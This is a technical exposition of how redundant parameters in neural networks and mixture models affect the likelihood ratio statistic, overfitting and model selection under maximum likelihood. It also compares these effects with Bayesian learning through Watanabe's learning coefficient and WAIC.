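If we view the model as a set of distributions instead of a set of weight settings, all the true weight settings become a single point. Near that point, a model with a spare unit looks like a cone with the truth at its tip. Every other distribution nearby can be described by a distance r ≥ 0 from the tip and a direction α. Fitzpatrick and Stewart (2021) note the similarity to polar coordinates in *Asymptotics for Markov chain mixture detection*. At r = 0, every direction gives the truth, so all of the unidentifiability is in α, and r is identifiable. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat scale r so that its Fisher information at the tip equals one in every direction, and they call a model with such coordinates locally conic.

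With Gaussian noise of variance one, r is the root mean square difference between the network's function and the true function. In the seven-parameter tanh network with one spare unit, if the first unit and the output bias stay at their true values, each choice of w₂, c₂ and the sign of v₂ defines a direction, and r is |v₂| times the root mean square of tanh(w₂x + c₂). Also moving the other weights gives further directions.

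Now fix one direction. What remains is a regular model with a single parameter r, except that the true value r = 0 lies on the boundary of the allowed range. Chernoff's result for boundaries applies, so twice the log-likelihood gain along this direction is approximately max(0, U(α))², where

U(α) = (1/√n) × the sum of v_α over the n training examples,

and v_α is the derivative of log p with respect to r at the tip. It has mean zero and variance one, so U(α) is roughly standard normal. With Gaussian noise, v_α is the noise ε times the shape of the departure from the true function, and U(α) measures how well that shape happens to match the noise. The best fit can use any direction, which gives

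W ≈ the maximum over α of max(0, U(α))².

If there are infinitely many directions, the normal approximation has to hold for all the U(α) at once, not just for each one separately. A set of functions v_α with this property is called a Donsker class. If the v_α form a Donsker class and some smoothness conditions hold, Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat prove that W converges to the same maximum taken over a Gaussian process, which is a family of normal variables with one member for each direction. The correlation between two members equals the correlation between their functions v_α.

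The chi-squared law is a special case. In a regular model with d parameters, the directions α are the points of the unit sphere in d dimensions, and U(α) = αᵀu, where u is the same vector of standard normal variables as in the proof of Wilks's theorem. U(α) is largest when α points along u, so the maximum of U(α)² is u₁² + … + u_d².

The estimated distance shrinks to zero at the rate 1/√n, as in a regular model, but the estimated direction need not converge. In a network, the fitted function approaches the true one, but the spare unit's incoming weights can still differ considerably from one training set to the next, however large the sets are.

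The new limit also has no single table of percentiles that works for every model. In *Testing the order of a model using locally conic parametrization*, Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1999) show that for ARMA models, a common family of time-series models, the limit is the same whatever the true process. For mixture models, the limit depends on the true distribution, so a researcher would have to know that distribution to look up the right percentile.

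### The best of m uncorrelated directions

A toy model shows that the parameter count only loosely determines the maximum. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into m equal slots. The model predicts some height on one slot and zero everywhere else, so its two parameters are the slot's position and the height. The true function is zero.

Functions on different slots do not overlap, so their variables U are uncorrelated. The height can have either sign, so W is the largest of m independent squared standard normals. Its median is about 7.3 for m = 100 and about 15.8 for m = 10,000, and it grows roughly like 2 log m. The model has two parameters for every m, and a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom has a median of 1.4.

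By contrast, a model with a separate height for each of 100 slots adds up all 100 squares, and the sum has a mean of 100. A model that fits only the best slot is therefore much less flexible than one that fits them all, but much more flexible than its count of two parameters suggests.

### The product model: two parameters, one degree of freedom

In the product model y = abx + ε with true slope zero, there are only two directions, a positive slope and a negative one, with variables U and −U. At least one of these is always non-negative, so the maximum is U², a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. For Gaussian noise this distribution is exact at every n, because the best fit is the least-squares line through the origin.

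The parameter count predicts a mean of 2, but the true mean is 1. The mean is also 1 when the true slope is 2, so the maximum likelihood fit is not affected by the set of true parameters crossing itself at slope zero. As Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat note, the maximised likelihood depends only on the family of distributions, not on how it is parameterised. How much a model overfits therefore depends on the shape of the set of functions near the true one, and unidentifiable weights alone do not make it overfit more.

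### A linear network that exceeds its parameter count

A slightly larger linear network gives the opposite result. It has ten inputs, one hidden unit without a nonlinearity and ten outputs:

y = a(b·x) + ε,

where a and b are vectors with ten components each, and the ten noise terms are independent with variance one. The network has 20 parameters. It can represent exactly the 10-by-10 matrices of rank at most one. Rescaling a against b removes one dimension, so these matrices form a set of dimension 19.

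Suppose the true map is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one. (Any other invertible covariance gives the same answer, because b can absorb it.) A direction is then a pair of unit vectors p and q, and U = pᵀZq, where Z is a 10-by-10 matrix of independent standard normals. The largest value of pᵀZq over all pairs is, by definition, the largest singular value of Z, and W is the square of that singular value.

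The mean of W can be estimated with the Tracy-Widom approximation for the largest singular value of a large random matrix. The approximation centres the square of that singular value at (√9 + √10)² ≈ 38.0, with a scale of 5.34. Since the Tracy-Widom distribution has mean −1.21, the mean of W is about 38.0 − 1.21 × 5.34 ≈ 31.5, which is well above both the number of parameters (20) and the number of dimensions (19).

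If the true map has rank one, the usual theory applies once the scale is fixed, and W has mean 19. Near a nonzero rank-one map, the network can vary in 19 fixed linear directions. The mean is larger at zero because the fit can use whichever rank-one pattern in a 100-dimensional space best matches the noise. The ratio of this mean to the dimension rises for larger square matrices, as the mean approaches four times the width of the matrix while the dimension is only about twice the width. The product model is the 1-by-1 version of this network. Every 1-by-1 matrix has rank at most one, so only the sign of the pattern can be chosen to match the noise.

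Fukumizu (1999), in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, found that when a three-layer linear network has spare units, its expected generalisation error is larger than the usual theory gives and depends on the rank of the true map. Applying the calculation above to a network with two hidden units illustrates this dependence. The maps of rank two form a set of dimension 36. If the true map has rank one, maximum likelihood fits 19 free dimensions and also the best rank-one pattern in the remaining 9-by-9 block, so the mean of W is about 19 + 27.8 = 46.8.

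### Hartigan's mixture: an unlimited supply of directions

The first proof that the statistic can grow without limit concerned a mixture of two normal distributions, not a network. In 1985 Hartigan considered data from a standard normal distribution and the model

(1 − p) N(0, 1) + p N(t, 1),

with unknown weight p and unknown mean t. The model gives the true distribution if p = 0, whatever t is, or if t = 0, whatever p is. Each nonzero t is a direction.

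For two large means s and t of the same sign, the correlation between the corresponding variables U is close to exp(−(s − t)²/2). When the means are three units apart, the correlation is about 0.01. Since t can be any real number, we can choose as many nearly uncorrelated variables as we like, and for large n the largest of them exceeds any fixed bound. W therefore tends to infinity, although the model has two parameters.

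The likelihood ratio statistic grows extremely slowly, at order log log n. Shi and Drton (2024) trace the history of this result in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*. Hartigan conjectured the rate, Bickel and Chernoff proved it in 1993 for the quadratic approximation of the statistic, and Liu and Shao completed the proof for the statistic itself in 2004. After subtracting log log n, the statistic has a limiting distribution of the Gumbel type, which typically describes the maximum of many random variables.

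The log log n rate can be derived from a rough count of directions. The variance of v_α for the direction t comes mainly from observations near 2t, and a sample of size n contains such observations only if t is below about √(½ log n). The number of usable, nearly uncorrelated directions is therefore proportional to √(log n). The largest of m squared normals is about 2 log m, which is about log log n when m is proportional to √(log n).

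This quantity is 1.9 for a thousand observations and 3.0 for a billion, so simulations could hardly have revealed the divergence. Shi and Drton list several chi-squared laws that researchers proposed based on simulations of a similar mixture with unknown means. Wolfe suggested doubling the degrees of freedom. Thode, Finch and Mendell found that the statistic was close to chi-squared with two degrees of freedom for samples of fewer than 1,000 observations. A finite-sample approximation can be useful even though the limit it suggests is wrong, but it may not hold for another model or sample size.

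Applied researchers also continued to use the chi-squared limit. In 2005, Frydman compared a single Markov chain with a mixture of two on the credit ratings of 848 corporate bond issuers, and used the limit to compute an approximate p-value. Fitzpatrick and Stewart discuss this analysis and prove that the likelihood ratio statistic tends to infinity for this model too.

### Tanh networks with one spare unit

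Fukumizu turned Hartigan's argument into a condition that is easy to check. In a locally conic model whose individual directions are regular, W exceeds every fixed bound with probability approaching one if the functions v_α converge to zero in probability along some sequence of directions.

Each v_α has variance one, so if it is close to zero on almost all examples, it must be very large on a few rare ones. Any fixed function has almost no correlation with a function concentrated on sufficiently rare examples. We can therefore choose K directions in turn, each nearly uncorrelated with the earlier ones. As n grows, their variables U become jointly normal and nearly independent, and the largest square is about 2 log K for large K. Since K is arbitrary, the largest square over all directions has no fixed bound as n grows.

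A single spare tanh unit meets the condition. When its incoming weight is very large, the unit and the output bias together produce a step function that is constant for inputs below a threshold t and zero above it. The step has mean square one if its height is 1/√F(t), where F(t) is the fraction of inputs below t. As t moves towards the lower end of the input distribution, the step becomes ever higher on ever fewer inputs, which gives the required sequence. Fukumizu's theorem covers every tanh network with one hidden layer, one input and at least one spare unit, with Gaussian noise or binary outputs. It places no limit on the size of the weights, and the proof relies on this.

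The theorem gives no rate for a single spare unit. Fukumizu cites a rate for a simpler case that Hayasaka and colleagues studied in 1996, where the one hidden unit is an exact step function, the true function is zero and the noise is Gaussian. The statistic then has order log log n, as in detecting a change point in a series.

When the training examples are sorted by input, a step that covers the first k of them improves the fit by S_k²/k, where S_k is the sum of their noise terms. For every k this improvement is the square of a standard normal variable, and the variables for positions k < l have correlation √(k/l). So only positions that differ by a large factor offer nearly independent chances to fit noise, and the number of such positions between 1 and n is proportional to log n. The largest improvement is therefore of order log log n.

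### Two spare units

The growth is much faster with two spare units. The difference between two steep tanh units is a bump that is nearly constant on an interval and nearly zero outside it. Bumps on separate intervals are almost uncorrelated, as in the example with slots. A larger training set allows more and narrower intervals.

Fukumizu divides a central part of the input range into m intervals, with m = n^γ for a small positive γ. If the m variables U behave like independent normals, the largest square is about 2 log m = 2γ log n. Because m grows with n, the ordinary central limit theorem does not cover all the variables at once. Fukumizu therefore uses a bound on the error of the normal approximation that is proportional to m^(11/2)/√n, which vanishes if γ is less than 1/11. A further lemma, which may require a still smaller γ, shows that the quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood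 holds for all the intervals together. Therefore, for some δ > 0, the probability that W is at least δ log n does not vanish as n grows.

Fukumizu (2002), in *Singularities of statistical models*, also announced an upper bound of order log n for regression with Gaussian noise or binary output, provided that the functions are bounded and form a class of finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how many points the class can separate in every possible way). Together with the lower bound, this makes log n the exact order when there are at least two spare tanh units. Fukumizu comments that the "degree of freedom" at the singularity can be infinite, if one counts the dimensions in which the estimate fluctuates.

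The theorem establishes the order of W but doesn't give a useful constant, because the proof allows only small values of γ. For n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8, so if W were 2 log n, it would be about 28, compared with a mean of 6 if the six parameters of the two spare units each added one degree of freedom.

### Hagiwara's bounds and the choice of network size

Hagiwara's work provides constants. Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001), in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression*, fitted networks to pure Gaussian noise with variance σ², so that every hidden unit was spare. For H bell-shaped hidden units or radial basis functions and n examples, they bound the expected mean squared training error from above by

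σ² − 2Hσ² (log n)/n.

The theory behind the parameter count gives σ² − dσ²/n instead. The mean of the likelihood ratio statistic W is at least about 2H log n, rather than d. For networks with more than two sigmoidal units, there is an upper bound of σ² − O((log n)/n), with no stated constant.

The value 2 log n per unit arises because a bell-shaped unit can become so narrow that it affects only one training example and removes that example's noise completely. The largest of the squares of n standard normals is about 2 log n. Further units can remove the next largest noise terms.

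*On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression* (Hagiwara, 2002) adds a lower bound on the expected generalisation error, which is larger than in regular models. Here the error is measured at the training inputs with new noise. A narrow bump fitted to one example's noise adds error whenever that input occurs again, but it may hardly matter on new inputs drawn at random, because few of them fall inside it. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to the usual generalisation gap, in which the inputs are also new.

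Hagiwara concludes that the network information criterion and AIC select networks that are too large. For one input, a bell-shaped unit has three parameters (position, width and height), so AIC accepts the unit if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 6. With 1,000 examples, 2 log n is about 14, so AIC will usually accept a unit that fits only noise.

Whether 2 log n exceeds the parameter count depends strongly on the number of inputs. A radial basis function with ten inputs has 12 parameters, and 2 log n exceeds 12 once n is above about 400. With 100 inputs it has 102 parameters, and 2 log n exceeds 102 only when n is above 10²². Hagiwara and colleagues say that the number of examples must be large enough for their bound to exceed the parameter count. For inputs as large as images, no realistic data set is large enough, so this bound does not show that the parameter count is too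 low. A better bound might show this, since a unit with many inputs can do more than isolate one example.

The outcome for BIC is less clear, because Fukumizu's log n bound does not prove that BIC chooses the wrong network. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, takes the bound to indicate that BIC is no longer consistent, meaning that it would not reliably find the true number of hidden units even with unlimited data. But the BIC penalty also grows like log n, so the outcome depends on the constants. Two spare tanh units with one input add six parameters and increase the penalty by 6 log n, while a single bump that isolates one example improves the fit term by only about 2 log n.

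### The reply: bounded weights restore a finite limit

Fukumizu's proofs require arbitrarily steep units. Rynkiewicz objects that weights are always bounded in practice, since computers store only bounded numbers and limiting the weights avoids numerical problems. Bounded weights prevent units from becoming arbitrarily steep and limit the number of nearly uncorrelated directions.

*Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (Rynkiewicz, 2018) proves that W then converges to a finite limit, the supremum of the squared positive part of a Gaussian process. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian noise and any fixed number of inputs. It puts an upper bound on all weights and requires every unit's incoming and outgoing weights to stay at least a small distance η from zero. The second condition rules out constant units and the silent units on which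 Fukumizu's divergence proof relies, so every spare unit has to duplicate a unit that the true function needs.

Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, removes the lower bounds, apart from a sign convention for the outgoing weights. The weights need only lie in a closed ball whose interior contains true parameters, and the noise no longer has to be Gaussian. The proof starts from an inequality that holds at every n. Let f be any function in the model, f₀ the true function, and h the difference f − f₀ divided by its root mean square. The amount by which f reduces the sum of squared errors relative to f₀ is at most

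(Σ εh)² / Σ h²,

where both sums run over the training examples. This is because the reduction has the form 2AZ − A², which cannot exceed Z². The bound no longer depends on how far f is from f₀, only on its direction h.

The proof must still control all the directions at once. Rynkiewicz shows that the number of small sets needed to cover them grows only like a power of 1/η, where η is now the size of the sets. The directions therefore form a Donsker class, and the reduction in squared error converges to σ² times the supremum of a squared Gaussian process. Near the truth, some directions come from first derivatives of the units, others from second derivatives (when the first-order effects of duplicate units cancel), and others from silent units, which may take any shape the weight bound allows. The approach builds on Liu and Shao's quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood, which *Asymptotics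 for likelihood ratio tests* derives for models with or without identifiability.

A finite limit makes it easy to choose the number of hidden units consistently. Under the conditions of the 2018 paper, Rynkiewicz proves that a penalised likelihood finds the true number with probability approaching one if the penalty for each additional unit tends to infinity but grows more slowly than n. BIC meets this requirement. Spare units improve the fit by an amount that stays bounded in probability, so a growing penalty eventually outweighs the improvement. A missing unit worsens the fit by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds the penalty saved by leaving it out. AIC adds a constant penalty per unit, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

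The theorems of Fukumizu and Rynkiewicz are compatible because Rynkiewicz fixes the bound on the weights before letting n grow. If the inputs lie in an interval of length one and no incoming weight exceeds M, a step cannot be much sharper than 1/M. A bump then has roughly M distinguishable positions, and the best of them gives a likelihood ratio statistic of about 2 log M. The bound has little effect while n is much smaller than M, so the statistic grows with log n, but it levels off once n is much larger than M.

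The argument that computer arithmetic bounds the weights is therefore weak. Double-precision numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸, and a bound that large has no effect at any possible sample size. A bound of 100, whether imposed directly or produced by a penalty on large weights, would matter. Even then, the finite limit depends on the bound, the architecture and the true function, and neither paper tabulates it.

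The likelihood ratio statistic can tend to infinity even when the parameters are bounded. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat mention an example by Ciuperca, a mixture of shifted exponential distributions, in which this happens with probability one half.

*On overfitting of multilayer perceptrons for classification* (Rynkiewicz, 2019) extends the finite limit to classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units and bounded weights. The set of directions grows with the number of spare units and with the bound on the weights. Rynkiewicz suggests that this explains why networks overfit more when the labels are random, since the best function is then constant and every hidden unit is spare. The explanation is plausible for networks with many examples per parameter, but the well-known experiments with random labels used networks with more parameters than examples, where Rynkiewicz says the theorem does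 not apply.

### Testing without the limiting distribution

To test whether a hidden unit is needed, one could estimate the likelihood ratio's distribution by simulating data from the fitted smaller network. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat suggest such methods where the supremum is intractable. Shi and Drton study an alternative by Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan that avoids limiting distributions.

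The method splits the data into two parts and fits the larger model to the first. On the second part, it divides the fitted model's likelihood by the highest likelihood that the smaller model can reach. If the smaller model is true, this ratio has a mean of at most one, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 with a probability of at most 5%. Rejecting the smaller model when the ratio exceeds 20 is therefore a valid 5% test at every sample size, with or without identifiability.

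Shi and Drton prove that, in Hartigan's mixture, this safe test detects small departures from the single normal distribution at the same rate, √((log log n)/n), as the ordinary likelihood ratio test. When the test is applied to networks, the larger network can be fitted badly without making the test invalid, but the smaller network's likelihood must be a true maximum. If training stops short of that maximum, the ratio is too large and the 5% guarantee fails.

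### From the maximum to the generalisation gap

In a regular model, the fit loses as much on new data as it gains on the training data. The same holds for a locally conic model in which the quadratic approximation is accurate in all directions at once. Along the best direction, the estimated distance is U/√n. Since the Fisher information for r is one, the divergence from the truth is half the squared distance:

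K ≈ U²/(2n) ≈ W/(2n).

Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat prove the corresponding limit for the estimated distance. The training gain per example is also W/(2n), so the expected gap is the mean of W divided by n. Half the expected maximum takes the place of d/2 in both the training error and the generalisation error, which agrees with Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models. As in the regular case, passing from limits to means requires that rare, very large values do not contribute too much. For bounded weights the effective number of parameters under maximum likelihood is therefore the mean of W. (Bayesian averaging over the same models gives different numbers.)

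| Model | True function | Parameter count d | Mean of W | Expected gap in nats for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product model | slope 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| product model | slope zero | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| linear network, 10 × 10, one hidden unit | rank one | 20 | 19 | 0.019 |
| the same | zero | 20 | about 31.5 | 0.032 |
| linear network, 10 × 10, two hidden units | rank two | 40 | 36 | 0.036 |
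| the same | rank one | 40 | about 46.8 | 0.047 |

For the linear network with one hidden unit, a criterion like AIC would need a penalty of 2 × 19 = 38 if the true map has rank one, but 63 if the true map is zero. AIC's own penalty is 40. No fixed penalty is right for both cases, and the user does not know which applies. Subtracting the redundant dimension from the parameter count lowers AIC's penalty to 38, which is correct in the first case but even further from the 63 needed in the second.

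### Almost spare units and imperfect training

These results assume that the truth lies exactly at the tip of the cone. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat also consider a truth at distance c/√n from the tip, where the data can only just detect the departure. This shifts U along each direction by c times that direction's correlation with the true departure. They prove this for each direction separately and conjecture the corresponding limit for the maximum over directions.

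Suppose the true map in the linear network with one hidden unit is a rank-one matrix of size c/√n. At c = 0, W has mean 31.5. As c grows, the noise has less influence on which pattern the fit selects, and the mean falls towards 19. The excess over the parameter count therefore persists as long as the unit's contribution is comparable to the estimation noise, but for a fixed nonzero contribution it disappears as n grows.

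The assumption that training finds the global maximum of the likelihood is harder to relax. A bump that isolates one noisy example may be the best fit, but gradient descent has to find it. When a tanh unit is already very steep, moving its threshold changes the loss only at inputs close to the threshold, so the gradient contains little information about where better positions are. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, found strong overtraining in tanh and linear networks with surplus hidden units: generalisation deteriorates as gradient descent continues. If training stops early, the network has not reached the maximum, and its training gain is smaller than W/(2n).

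The network results also keep the architecture fixed while n grows, and all of them concern networks with a single hidden layer. The locally conic construction does not depend on the number of layers. Applying it to a deep network would require describing every direction in which the network's function can move away from the true function, including those in which weights in several layers must change together, as a and b must in the product model.

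## Proofs about Bayesian learning: why the same redundancy can lower the effective count

Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting weights, so every extra direction in which a redundant network can depart from the truth gives it another way to fit the noise. Bayesian learning instead multiplies a prior density π(θ) by the likelihood of the training data, normalises the result to get the posterior distribution, and predicts with the average of p(y | x, θ) over all weight settings, weighted by the posterior. Its error depends on how much of the prior lies on weights that are nearly right, and redundancy increases that share. Sumio Watanabe made this idea precise and proved it in his singular learning theory.

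### The learning coefficient

Let V(t) be the prior probability of all weights whose divergence K(θ) from the truth is at most t. As the tolerance t goes to zero,

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If λ is small, nearly optimal weights remain plentiful as the tolerance tightens. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the conditions: the weights lie in a bounded, closed set, the prior is smooth and positive, and K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point.

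In a regular model, K is shaped like a bowl near the true parameter. The weights with K ≤ t fill an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √t, so V(t) is proportional to t^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The coefficient cannot exceed d/2 if the model contains the truth and the prior is positive at a true parameter. K is never negative and is zero at that parameter, so K grows at most in proportion to the squared distance near it. The region K ≤ t therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to √t, so V(t) cannot shrink faster than t^(d/2).

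For the product model y = abx + ε with true slope zero, K is a constant times a²b². Take K = a²b² and a uniform prior on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. The condition K ≤ t means |ab| ≤ √t, and integrating over the square gives

V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log 1/t).

So λ = ½ and m = 2, although d/2 = 1. At t = 0.0001, nearly optimal weights make up 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the regular loss a² + b².

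In the seven-parameter tanh network with one spare unit, K grows quadratically in five directions and is flat in two where the spare unit is silent. Each quadratic direction contributes ½, so λ = 5/2. Where the spare unit is a duplicate, K grows quadratically in only four directions. In two others it grows with the fourth power of the step, so the tolerance t allows steps of size t^(1/4), and each contributes ¼. The last direction is flat and contributes nothing. The total is again 5/2, compared with d/2 = 7/2. The learning coefficient therefore reflects higher-order growth that the rank of the Fisher information matrix does not capture.

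For more complicated models, the standard method uses Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) explains that the theorem provides local coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which K is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j). The change of coordinates multiplies the prior by a factor that behaves like a product of powers u_j^(h_j). The smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all j and all the coordinate systems is λ, and the largest number of coordinates that attain it in the same system is m. The function a²b² already has the required form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = ½ and m = 2. Finding the coordinates for a network is much harder. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) automates the calculation for any polynomial with rational coefficients,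 but only for two parameters.

### From volume to prediction error

The Gaussian approximation behind BIC fails for singular models. For M, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, Watanabe's theorem gives instead

−log M = −ℓ(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The left-hand side is the free energy. A rough argument gives the two growing terms. After n examples, weights with K far above 1/n have negligible likelihood compared with the truth, while those with K below 1/n fit almost as well as the truth. So M is roughly the likelihood of the truth times V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The hard part of the proof is showing that noise in the training data changes only the bounded remainder.

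In the product model with n = 1,000, the two terms come to 3.5 − 1.9, or about 1.5 nats. The corresponding term in BIC, (d/2) log n, is 6.9.

The expected prediction error follows from a simple identity. The ratio of M for n + 1 examples to M for n examples is exactly the probability that Bayesian learning gives to the next example. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the expected increase in the free energy. The truth's own loss accounts for part of this increase, and the rest is about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n. Thus

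expected extra loss on new data compared with the truth ≈ λ/n.

A regular model has d/(2n), so 2λ is the effective number of parameters for this error.

Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, states the assumptions in full. The model must contain the true distribution, and the log-likelihood must be analytic in the weights and have finite moments up to at least the sixth. The weights must lie in a closed, bounded set, because infinity is usually a singularity too. This excludes the infinitely steep tanh units that make the likelihood ratio statistic diverge. If the truth is outside the model, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must also be at most a constant times its mean. According to *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025), this variance condition holds if the model contains the truth or is regular.

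### Averaging against maximising

For linear networks, the Bayesian and maximum likelihood values can be compared exactly or almost exactly. In the table, the Bayesian values come from the formula that Aoyagi restates, and the maximum likelihood values come from the means of the likelihood ratio statistic W calculated earlier.

| Model | True function | Parameter count d | Bayesian effective count 2λ | Maximum likelihood effective count, mean of W |
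|---|---|---|---|---|
| product model | slope 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| product model | slope zero | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| linear network, 10 × 10, one hidden unit | rank one | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| the same | zero | 20 | 10 | about 31.5 |
| linear network, 10 × 10, two hidden units | rank two | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| the same | rank one | 40 | 28 | about 46.8 |

When every hidden unit is necessary, Bayesian learning and maximum likelihood give the same effective parameter count. With a spare unit, the Bayesian count falls and the maximum likelihood count rises, even though the network and the true distribution are the same for both methods.

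The network y = a(b·x) + ε with a true map of zero shows why. Its divergence is ½|a|²|b|², so most nearly optimal weights have one vector of ordinary length and the other close to zero. When b has ordinary length, the data confine the ten components of a to a range of about 1/√n, which contributes 10/2 = 5 to λ, but leave the direction of b largely undetermined. Maximum likelihood picks the direction that best fits the noise. The posterior also gives more weight to directions that fit the noise well, but Bayesian prediction averages over all the directions, so their errors partly cancel. With 1,000 examples, the expected extra loss is about 0.005 nats for Bayesian learning and 0.016 for maximum likelihood.

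*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result that the expected error of maximum likelihood is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process. In regular models C = λ = d/2, but in singular models C is generally greater than λ. The product model is an exception because it has only two directions.

### Coefficients for deeper and wider networks

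Aoyagi's 2025 paper gives the exact coefficient and multiplicity for linear networks of any depth with biases. Suppose that every layer has ten units and the true function is zero. The formula then gives:

| Layers of weights | Parameter count d | d/2 | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 220 | 110 | 42.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 550 | 32.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 5,500 | 32.5 | 901 |

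Adding layers lowers the coefficient at first and then leaves it unchanged, while the parameter count grows without limit. All these networks represent the same functions, so the coefficient changes only because the weights parameterise those functions differently.

The multiplicity in the last row shows why a small λ does not by itself guarantee a small error at a given sample size n. With λ = 32.5 and m = 901, the expression λ log n − (m − 1) log log n is negative for all practical n and turns positive only at about n = 10⁵⁹. The true expected penalty can never be negative, so at any realistic sample size the bounded remainder matters as much as the terms the theorem gives.

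Exact results are rarer for tanh networks. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) restates the exact coefficient λ for a network with one input, one output, H hidden units and no biases, when the true function is zero. With 100 hidden units, λ is 5, while half the parameter count is 100. The coefficient grows like √H/2 because units with small incoming weights are nearly linear and largely duplicate one another.

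The same paper compares training all the weights with training only the outgoing ones. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs, 10,000 hidden units and a true function that is again zero, fixing the incoming weights at random values gives a regular model with a million adjustable weights and λ = 500,000. Training the incoming weights as well doubles the parameter count, but λ is then at most 13,737. This bound comes from the region of weight space where all the incoming weights are small. Keeping them small lowers the prior probability, but the data then constrain far fewer combinations of the outgoing weights.

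For every true function and every n, training more weights cannot raise the free energy above its average value for fixed random weights. This is because the probability M with all weights trained is the average, over random incoming weights, of the probabilities with those weights fixed, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The figures in the result, however, require n to be much larger than the number of hidden units. For a network with many inputs and a single output, the upper bound is no better than the value for fixed weights.

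ReLU networks are not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not apply to them directly. Aoyagi treats networks with one hidden layer by dividing the input space into regions where the same units are active, because the network is linear within each region. For deep ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound on the expected free energy:

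n times the truth's expected loss + λ_ReLU log n + C.

If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network, however many unneeded layers the trained network has. For example, a true network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, so λ_ReLU = 30.5. Adding 20 layers to the trained network does not change this, as long as each has at least five units.

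The proof uses a large set of weights that reproduce the true network. Spare units have negative incoming weights and biases, so they stay inactive. In the surplus layers, five units pass the signal on with a positive bias that keeps them active, and the last layer subtracts the accumulated biases. The spare weights can vary freely within these limits, so only the parameters of the true network add to the log n term.

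The spare weights can still affect C, which does not depend on n but can depend on the architecture. With a prior symmetric around zero, each weight that must be negative halves the available prior probability, so in this construction C can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights. For a network with millions of them, C could exceed 30.5 log n at any practical sample size. Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that the prediction error is at most about λ_ReLU/n if it has a large-sample expansion of the usual form.

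For many other networks, researchers have only upper bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) obtains such bounds by calculating the coefficient on a convenient part of the nearly optimal set. This part has no more volume than the whole set, so its coefficient is at least as large as the true one.

### WAIC: estimating the gap without counting

The coefficient λ depends on the true function, which is unknown in practice, and it gives only the error on new data. Watanabe introduces a second number, the singular fluctuation ν, to describe the training error as well. Relative to the true function, the expected extra loss is λ/n on new data and (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data, so the generalisation gap is 2ν/n. In regular models λ = ν = d/2, so the two extra losses have the same size, d/(2n), with opposite signs, and the gap is d/n. The two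 sizes can differ in singular models.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates this gap from the training data. It compares two training losses:

- The Bayes training loss is the loss of the averaged prediction.
- The Gibbs training loss is the average loss of individual weight settings drawn from the posterior.

The Gibbs loss is never smaller, because averaging predictions before taking the logarithm cannot increase the loss. The difference measures how much the sampled networks disagree about the probability of each training example. WAIC adds twice this difference to the Bayes training loss:

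WAIC = Bayes training loss + 2 (Gibbs training loss − Bayes training loss).

When the disagreements are small, the added term is approximately the posterior variance of log p(y | x, θ), averaged over the training examples. In a regular model that contains the truth, each of the d independent directions that the data constrain adds about 1/n to this variance, for a total of about d/n, as in AIC. If the model is regular but wrong, the term approaches Tr(H⁻¹C)/n, as in TIC. In a singular model, neither formula applies, but the variance still corrects the training loss by the right amount on average. Watanabe proved that this relation between the training losses and the expected loss on new data holds for any true distribution, prior and type of singularity that meet the assumptions above. WAIC needs no parameter count because it measures how much the predictions vary across the sampled networks.

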